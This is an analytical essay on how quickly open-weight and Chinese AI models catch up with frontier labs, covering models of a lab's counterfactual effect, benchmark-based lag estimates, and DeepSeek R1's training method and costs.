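# How quickly rivals catch up with frontier AI labs, and what that means for the effect of any one lab

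## The argument from fast catch-up

The *frontier* is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company working at or very near that level. In late 2026, the usual list of frontier labs is Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model third as of 18 November on an index that combines several evaluations into one score, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

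Commentators disagree about which companies belong to the leading group. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that three companies dominated until recently, but that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google because OpenAI lacks the access to public capital that Anthropic gained by listing its shares. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) also identifies two contenders, but names Anthropic and OpenAI. Their best public models tie at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Pejic judged the companies by their ability to pay for future models, while Parekh started from the quality of their current ones.

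A high score on one test does not put a developer on that list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall on 28 October, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also reported that several models from outside the three labs, including Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat it on a test of knowledge work. Those models were still behind it in general capability.

A *frontier position* means being one of the few developers whose newest models are at or very near the frontier, and staying there. A developer can reach the frontier and then fall behind, as Google did in 2026. It went more than seven months without releasing a new proprietary model above its Flash class, the cheaper and faster line. When it released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, its previous model above that class scored 30 on the index, while Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Artificial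 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as "back" among the top three. Four weeks later, Carbon led the index with 59. Three weeks after that, Neon scored 61 and came third.

### Why people ask about one lab

Would the world look much different if one of these labs did not exist? The question matters most for a lab whose founders gave safety as their reason for starting it, because such a lab builds the technology its founders consider dangerous. Whether that makes sense depends on what would have happened without the lab.

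Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the main case. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the company's reasons for wanting frontier models. Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger is likely to come only from studying them. Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off, because safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

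Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. The implicit reasoning is that a release adds less to a race between developers when comparable systems are already out.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's existence a "calculated bet". It argues that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, so labs that put safety first should be among the leaders and should not "cede that ground" to others who care less about safety. This is a company's account of its own purpose, and it assumes that if one lab gave up its place, somebody else would take it.

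Critics have a different view of what would happen without Anthropic. The essay *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* treats Anthropic as one of only two or three real competitors at the frontier, whose presence puts extra pressure on OpenAI to release products with less testing. A company has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, and it will give them less weight when a rival might launch first. This can happen even if nobody at OpenAI worries about human extinction. The essay estimates that Anthropic is currently shortening the time until very powerful AI arrives "at least a little", though not that much.

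### Two ways of counting a new lab

These two positions use two simple models to count a lab's effect. Each model assumes something different about what the world would be like without the lab.

The *fixed-slot model* is the assumption that outside limits set the number of frontier labs, so that a new lab takes a place another would have filled. Suppose the supply of advanced chips and investors' money can support three frontier labs. These are A, B and C, and lab D is next in line. C spends a fifth of its computing power on safety research; D, with the same amount of computing power, would have spent a twentieth. If nobody had founded C, D would have taken its place, and there would still be three labs racing about as hard. C's effect is the difference between C and D, which is 15% of one lab's computing power going to safety research instead of something else.

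The *additive model* is the assumption that a new lab joins the existing ones and displaces none. Suppose that A and B are the only frontier labs and that each tests a new model for ten weeks before release. C enters, neither A nor B leaves, and both cut their testing to eight weeks because they fear losing customers to C. C's effect is then everything C does itself, plus the two weeks of testing lost at each of the other labs.

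The choice between these two models can decide whether C looks like a good thing. A careful C is a clear gain if it keeps D out. If it keeps nobody out, its good work has to make up for the weeks of testing that A and B gave up. People who argue about Anthropic often agree on most of the facts but disagree on this point, sometimes without saying so. A full comparison of the models has to come after the evidence on catch-up, because fast catch-up could undermine both.

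### The argument, step by step

A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches a capability level soon after the leader, partly by using what the leader revealed. It may reproduce methods that the leader published, build on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example with its models of 2025. From the existence of fast followers, one can build an argument that a single lab matters little:

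1. Capabilities spread within months. What only the leader's model can do today, several developers' models will soon be able to do.
2. So many developers can contest a frontier position.
3. So a lab that occupies a position keeps no one out, and one more lab adds little to the competition that already exists.
4. So the fixed-slot model and the additive model both overstate what one lab's presence changes.

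The second step depends on the word *contestable*. A position is contestable if a newcomer can take or match it at a cost that the newcomer can bear and largely recover. A government might be able to pay to match the frontier once, for prestige, without ever recovering the money, but a company that had to recover it from customers might then decline to try. In a contestable field, there are few leaders because few others have tried or because the leaders happen to be ahead for now, and others could still enter.

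The third step applies fast catch-up to labs A to D. Under the fixed-slot model, C earned credit for keeping the less careful D away from the frontier, but that credit disappears if D can get there anyway. Under the additive model, C earned blame for pushing A and B to test less. But if A and B already expect a dozen followers to match them within months, they have cut their testing about as far as competition will make them, so C adds little pressure.

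The argument therefore rules out both the supporters' claim that a safety-focused lab stops a worse developer from taking its place and the opponents' claim that it set off or intensified the race. It does not apply to the work that C does with its own staff and computers, such as its safety research. Whether rivals would have produced or copied that research as well is a separate question.

Parts of this argument appear in several debates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, comes close to its conclusion in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks little would change if safety-minded people withdrew from AI development, because too many others want to race. His reasoning depends on what rivals want and assumes nothing about how quickly they can copy, so someone could accept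 his conclusion while doubting that capabilities spread fast, or reject it while believing that they do.

Investors have their own version of this argument. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, described the fear that if open models stay close enough to the best closed ones at a fraction of the cost, AI models will become a commodity and the leading labs will lose their profit margins. This worry is about money, while the debate over Anthropic is about safety, but the reasoning in both is that being ahead is worth little because followers come close quickly.

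Anthropic has also used the catch-up premise. In June 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, proposed a coordinated mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the company's view that, without coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" players catch up. This is in some tension with the bet on holding ground at the frontier, because if less cautious developers are that close behind, a careful lab's presence there may not keep much from them. The two positions may still be compatible, depending on what "catch up" means, since overtaking a lab that has slowed down is different from keeping level with one that has not.

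### Three things that "rivals catch up" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three claims, and they are not equally demanding.

*Matching* is the claim that rivals soon reach a level the leader has already passed. That level is fixed, and the follower knows it can be reached. The follower often also knows roughly how the leader reached it, and may be able to test and imitate the leader's model.

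*Holding* is the claim that rivals can take a frontier position and keep it. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a follower's newest models must be at or very near it in each successive generation. Google had clearly matched earlier frontier levels but still fell out of the top three in 2026.

*Advancing* is the claim that rivals could push the frontier forward at roughly the same pace without a leader to learn from. They would have no demonstration that the next level was possible, and no published methods or outputs from a better model to work with.

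In *The moat is moot*, a personal blog post about what AI companies are worth, Nicolas (2026) distinguishes matching a rival's model from holding the lead. Nicolas argues that critics are right that rivals match individual models, but wrong to conclude that the labs are interchangeable, because the contest is over "who stays ahead". The distinction is sound, whether or not the argument is correct about share prices. Advancing is also distinct from both, and an invented example with one leader and one follower shows how much the three can differ. The scores are for each company's best model on the date given.

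| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 80 |
| July, year 1 | 120 | 100 |
| January, year 2 | 140 | 120 |

The *lag* is the time between the first model to reach a level and the follower's first model to reach it. In the table, the lag is six months at both 100 and 120. Matching is true here because the follower reaches every level the leader does, six months later.

The *gap* is the difference in score between the leader's and the follower's best models on the same date, and it is 20 points on every line. If that is too far back to count as very near the frontier, then Holding is false, because the follower has never held a frontier position and, on this pattern, never will.

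Now suppose that the follower gets most of its improvement from studying the leader's releases. Its *own progress*, the improvement it would make with nothing further to learn from the leader, is 5 points every six months. If the leader had closed down just after its January model, the follower would still have reached 100 in July of year 1, since everything it needed was already out. It would then have needed another two years to gain 20 points, reaching 120 in July of year 3. With the leader in business, the world had a model at that level in July of year 1. Advancing is false as well, and the leader's absence would have delayed the frontier by two years, even though the follower was never more than six months behind.

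Real cases are messier, mainly because there is more than one leader. If three labs are close together at the top, a follower that loses one can still learn from the other two. But the example shows where the argument needs support. Evidence that capabilities spread within months supports a claim about matching, but contesting a frontier position also involves holding it. A conclusion about what a lab's presence changes requires evidence about advancing as well, because removing that lab may also remove the leader that everyone else was learning from. The sections below test the three claims separately, beginning with matching and the size of the lag.

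## How far behind the followers are, and how this is measured

Most measurements of catch-up compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. Others compare Chinese developers with American ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons often involve the same follower, but they can give different estimates of the gap.

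### From a list of scores to a lag

A lag and a gap both come from a list of models with a release date and a score for each. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, worked out lags from the Artificial Analysis index as it stood on 17 June 2026, the day after the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. For that model the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take an open-weight model that scored higher than every open-weight model before it, and note its release date, D. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and D is 16 June 2026.
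2. Find the earliest date, T, on which any closed model had reached that score. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and T is 5 March 2026.
3. Subtract one date from the other. The lag is D − T, which is 103 days, or 3.4 months.
4. For the gap, take the best closed model available on date D and subtract the scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so the gap is 9 points.

The lag is the time since the leader first reached the level that the follower has just reached, so it does not depend on how far the leader has advanced since then. If Claude Fable 5 had scored 80, the lag would still have been 3.4 months, but the gap would have been 29 points.

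Of the 324 open-weight models on the list, 23 set a new open-weight record when they came out. Their lags range from 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) to 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026). The older figures are less reliable because the index uses tests hard enough for today's models, and 2023 models score so low on them that their order is partly noise.

This method measures the lag on the day a follower releases a record-setting model, when the lag is shortest. If no open-weight model better than GLM-5.2 had come out by 16 July, the lag would have grown to 4.4 months. Epoch AI avoids this problem by measuring the lag for every day. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which that model would have matched the frontier. The average lag was four months.

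That figure depends on what "level" means. Scores are estimates, so Epoch randomly redrew its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the redraws. Under this rule, the follower can score somewhat lower and still pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

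The gap averaged 8 ECI points over the same five months, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023. The unrounded estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The two results do not show that the lag grew from three months to four, because the later figure lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The earlier average also covers very different episodes. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a few weeks in the summer of 2024.

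### One model, several lags

Different testers have reached very different estimates of how far the same open-weight models trail the frontier. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The company's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated it shortly after release and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

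CAISI's method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the fit estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can place two models on one scale even if they did not take all the same tests.

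On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its ability to carry out cyberattacks was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had placed the model between the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests.

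Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models only on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each of which requires a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in software. The second is a set of "ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

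| Basis of the lag, in months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 | 2 or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | 5 | 4 |
| Long cyber ranges, from AISI | more than 7 | just under 7 |
| Overall capability, from CAISI (May and July) | about 8 | about 6 |

Estimates of a single model's lag behind the frontier range from two months to eight, a wider spread than sampling error can explain. They differ because the testers gave the models different tasks.

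### Why the answers differ

Some benchmarks are public, so anyone can read the questions, while others are private, meaning the tester withholds the questions or the answers. Without copying the answers, a developer can still train for a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic its tasks, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. The score then rises faster than the model's usefulness on other work. Consistent with this, they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may score above it on the benchmarks they picked.

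CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | public | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | public | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | public | 74% | 81% | 7 |
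| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 71% | 39 |

Four of the five public tests show a small difference, and both of the less accessible ones show a large one. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek scored badly on them. But the largest difference is on the fifth public test, although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score there from part of the tasks. Some of the small differences also have a simpler explanation, which is that the tests are too easy for the leader. GPT-5.5 scores 100% in mathematics, so that test can't measure the full size of its lead.

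A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks supports the same conclusion. It measures the lag as the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. In spring 2026, the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones, based on about 110 crossings in all.

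The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can make a model perform below its real level. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models cross its thresholds early. CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one public test, and still found a lag of eight months.

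The measured lag depends on the kind of work as well as on whether the test is private. Lags in coding tend to be short. Cloutier and colleagues used a set of benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on that set after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months in September 2026 on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. Even in coding, a private test can change the result. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

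Kimi K3 shows that a model can be close to the top on a general score but much further behind on a specific ability. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5. Six days later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best models gained full control of the target on an average of 20, and Kimi K3 on none. These averages are rough, because the institutes ran only a few tests and Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Even so, they suggest that Kimi K3 was further behind in cyber ability than its general score implied.

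#### Where the clock starts and stops

People who agree on every benchmark score can still report different lags, depending on whether they compare benchmarks separately or combine them. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 crossed thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first, which makes the lag 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one score, on which R1 fell 12 points short. By that measure, DeepSeek caught up only with its May 2025 update, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

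These choices also affect whether the lag seems to be shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era halved from one era to the next. The lag also shrinks in yaroslavvb's figures, from nearly 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities fell less, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Epoch's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, was 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of AISI's mid-2026 range. The tests differ too much for these results to establish a trend in either direction.

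Every lag so far is measured from one public release to another, but a leader may have a model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. For Anthropic's Mythos, they estimate 114 days between the end of training, which they assume came in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. If a follower releases its models as soon as they are ready, a 114-day wait by the leader makes the published lag nearly four months shorter than the lag in what the two companies can build. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such waits are not new, so they do not explain why the lag would have become shorter. But the waits do mean that published lags generally understate the leaders' advantage, and more so if a leader never releases its best model.

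#### Levels that nobody has matched yet

A *backward-looking* lag is the time since the leader was at the best follower's current level. A *forward-looking* lag is the time the followers will need to reach the leader's current level. Someone estimating how long a new capability will stay limited to a few labs needs the forward-looking lag, but only the backward-looking lag can be measured now.

Averaging only completed catch-ups can understate how far behind followers are. Suppose followers matched three capability levels after 4, 5 and 6 months, but still haven't matched a fourth after 9. The average of the completed cases is 5 months. Including the fourth raises it to at least 6, and it keeps rising until followers match that level. An average of past lags predicts the next one only if the next level is about as hard to copy as the earlier ones.

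This may not hold for cyber capabilities. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The open-weight models in AISI's 4-to-7-month estimate had matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether later open-weight models will catch up as quickly. About three months after the jump, Kimi K3 had not matched the two closed models.

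### What happened when the index changed

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in stages in the second half of 2026, which provides a test of how much a small gap on the old version meant. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models had no room left to improve. According to Artificial Analysis, the next update raised the share of the index based on evaluations with private tasks or answers to more than 40%. Version 5 followed in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists nine component tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category at 25% each.

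Moonshot's results looked much worse on the new version. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an AI entrepreneur's article on why American models have pulled ahead again, gives the scores for early December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, came twelfth with 47. The same model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Its predecessor had been 3 points behind the leader in July, and the gap was now 18.

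Moonshot's gaps to the leader five months apart are not directly comparable, so they don't show that it fell six times as far behind. The researcher Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed as well as the models. A point on version 5 is a different unit from a point on version 4. The leader had also changed, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Rankings count models rather than companies, so a company with several good models can push a rival down several places. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten.

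Even so, the change suggests that the summer's figures may have understated the gap. Artificial Analysis made the tests harder, more private and closer to long pieces of real work, and the follower's position got worse, as one would expect from the government evaluations and the private benchmarks. 祁 also thinks the new version may have exposed a difference that older benchmarks did not fully show. The best evidence would be scores for the same models on both versions, because a fall in rank alone cannot show how much of the change comes from the tests and how much from new American releases.

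To convert the 18-point gap into months, one would have to find the first closed model that reached 47 on version 5 and count from its release date to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If the leaders' scores rose quickly during 2026, the gap could correspond to a fairly short lag.

### China and the United States

Whether a model's weights are open and where its developer is based are separate questions. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, so it counts as a Chinese model but not an open-weight one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, is an open-weight model from an American leader. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so until the weights were out it could narrow the Chinese lag but not the open-weight one. The distinction mattered more before the summer of 2024, because Meta made some of the best open-weight models and Chinese ones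 were much further behind.

Estimates of China's lag are somewhat longer than the general estimates for open-weight models. CAISI found in May 2026 that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. The average gap in Epoch AI's series, as 祁 reports it, is about seven months, though at times it has been about four.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3% by October. The same calculation on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 28% behind.

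These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the scale. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5.5 scores 158, so GPT-4 is only 20% behind a model that came out three years later. A 6% difference could therefore represent many months of progress.

Both comparisons leave out American companies with closed models, which matter when asking who could take a lab's place. In Epoch's data, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. In July, Artificial Analysis counted six labs, including Meta and SpaceXAI, with a model above 50 on its index, when the leader was at 60. One or two labs had led that index for most of the time since late 2022, and it was unusual for so many others to be within ten points. The lag for open-weight or Chinese models may therefore overstate how far behind the nearest outside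 rival is.

### The best current range

The best estimate for 2026 is that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to eight months. CAISI's overall results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the two ends of that range, and Epoch's stricter rule and its autumn estimates for cyber and spatial tasks fall between them. Estimates of two to four months come from developers' own results, the old Artificial Analysis index or a generous definition of a tie. The longest estimates, of up to ten months, come from private benchmarks that may be slightly unfair to open-weight models. The better estimate for China's lag behind the United States is seven to eight months, though Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine.

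The best open-weight models had reached the level of frontier models released six to eight months earlier, counted between public releases. This range does not predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, and its most recent measurement dates from October, before Google's latest release. It supports the claim that rivals match the leaders' earlier models in well under a year. Those rivals are still some way from the frontier. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, so a lag of six to eight months spans about four releases.

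## Published methods and open weights: DeepSeek's 2025 models and after

The best-known case of fast catch-up began in September 2024, when OpenAI showed that a model became much better at mathematics and programming if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain its method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its weights and a description of its training. DeepSeek has also reported its computing time and some of its failures, so outsiders can check some details that companies usually keep private.

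### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, gave many results but few details of the method. The model writes out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. OpenAI had trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the model spent longer on each question.

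OpenAI withheld o1's training algorithm, training questions and rules for awarding rewards. *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities* reports that OpenAI's research lead, Jerry Tworek, called the algorithm completely new, but describes the company as vague about the details. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage, so rivals could not train on them.

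Even so, a rival now knew that this kind of training worked and that more of it would keep improving results, though the rival had to work out the rest itself.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how they turned it into a first reasoning model, R1-Zero. One round of the training goes like this:

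1. Take a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to it, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward each answer by fixed rules, for being correct and for keeping to the required format. Nobody judges the reasoning itself.
4. Score each answer against its group. If r is the answer's reward, the score is (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.
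5. Adjust the model so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. The method limits how far the model can move in one adjustment.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The fewer correct answers in the group, the higher each one scores. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

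This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing time.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown the model how to check its work.

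R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

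The table compares R1 with the models in OpenAI's announcement. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 45% | 80% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 2,029 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 73% | 72% |

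R1 was far ahead of o1-preview on tasks with easily checked answers and about level with it on other tasks. This helps explain why estimates of R1's lag range from 4.3 to 8.5 months. By December 2024 OpenAI had a stronger version of o1. R1 matched it in competition mathematics, but on a test of short factual questions R1 got 30% right and the stronger o1 got 47%.

### What the cost figures include

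DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness rests on two cost figures, $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. Both come from multiplying the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours for V3 are in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for R1 are in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
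|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending it to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 covers only the last three stages and is about 5% of the total cost. Scientific American ran *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* under a line about a model made for $300,000, although the article says this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

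The total leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent to develop the models. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 figure has no entry for preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used a different type of chip, or for failed attempts on smaller models. Neither figure includes salaries, and DeepSeek reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers (Second Thoughts, *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*).

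Estimates for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, give a rough idea of how much the trial runs might add to V3's cost. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that computing cost $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million for the whole project, including experiments and failures. For Meta's copy of GPT-3, he estimated $1.7 million and $6 million. If V3's total was also three and a half to four times the cost of its final run, DeepSeek spent $20 million to $23 million on computing for it.

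Owning the chips costs still more. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H800. He could not confirm the number, but valued that many chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $41 million to buy. DeepSeek could use them again for the next model, so a rental price is a fair measure of what a single run costs.

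The published figures help estimate what it would cost to repeat the final runs on rented chips if one already knew exactly what to do. A newcomer would have to spend more than that to reach DeepSeek's position, and the figures are a poor guide to how much more. The claim that newcomers can challenge frontier labs depends on that larger sum.

### Amodei's reply, and how it has held up

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his essay in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out. He argued that V3's low cost was roughly what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by about four times a year. American models of V3's type were nearly a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was somewhat worse, which he estimated accounted for another factor of two, so he considered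 it normal for V3 to be about eight times cheaper than the American models.

Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicts. This result is sensitive to the factor of two for Sonnet's higher quality. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the threshold would be about $22 million, and V3 would be cheaper than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost $30 million. Amodei based the adjustment on Sonnet's lead in practical coding and on Anthropic's own tests, which outsiders could not fully check. He also had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay defended American export controls on chips.

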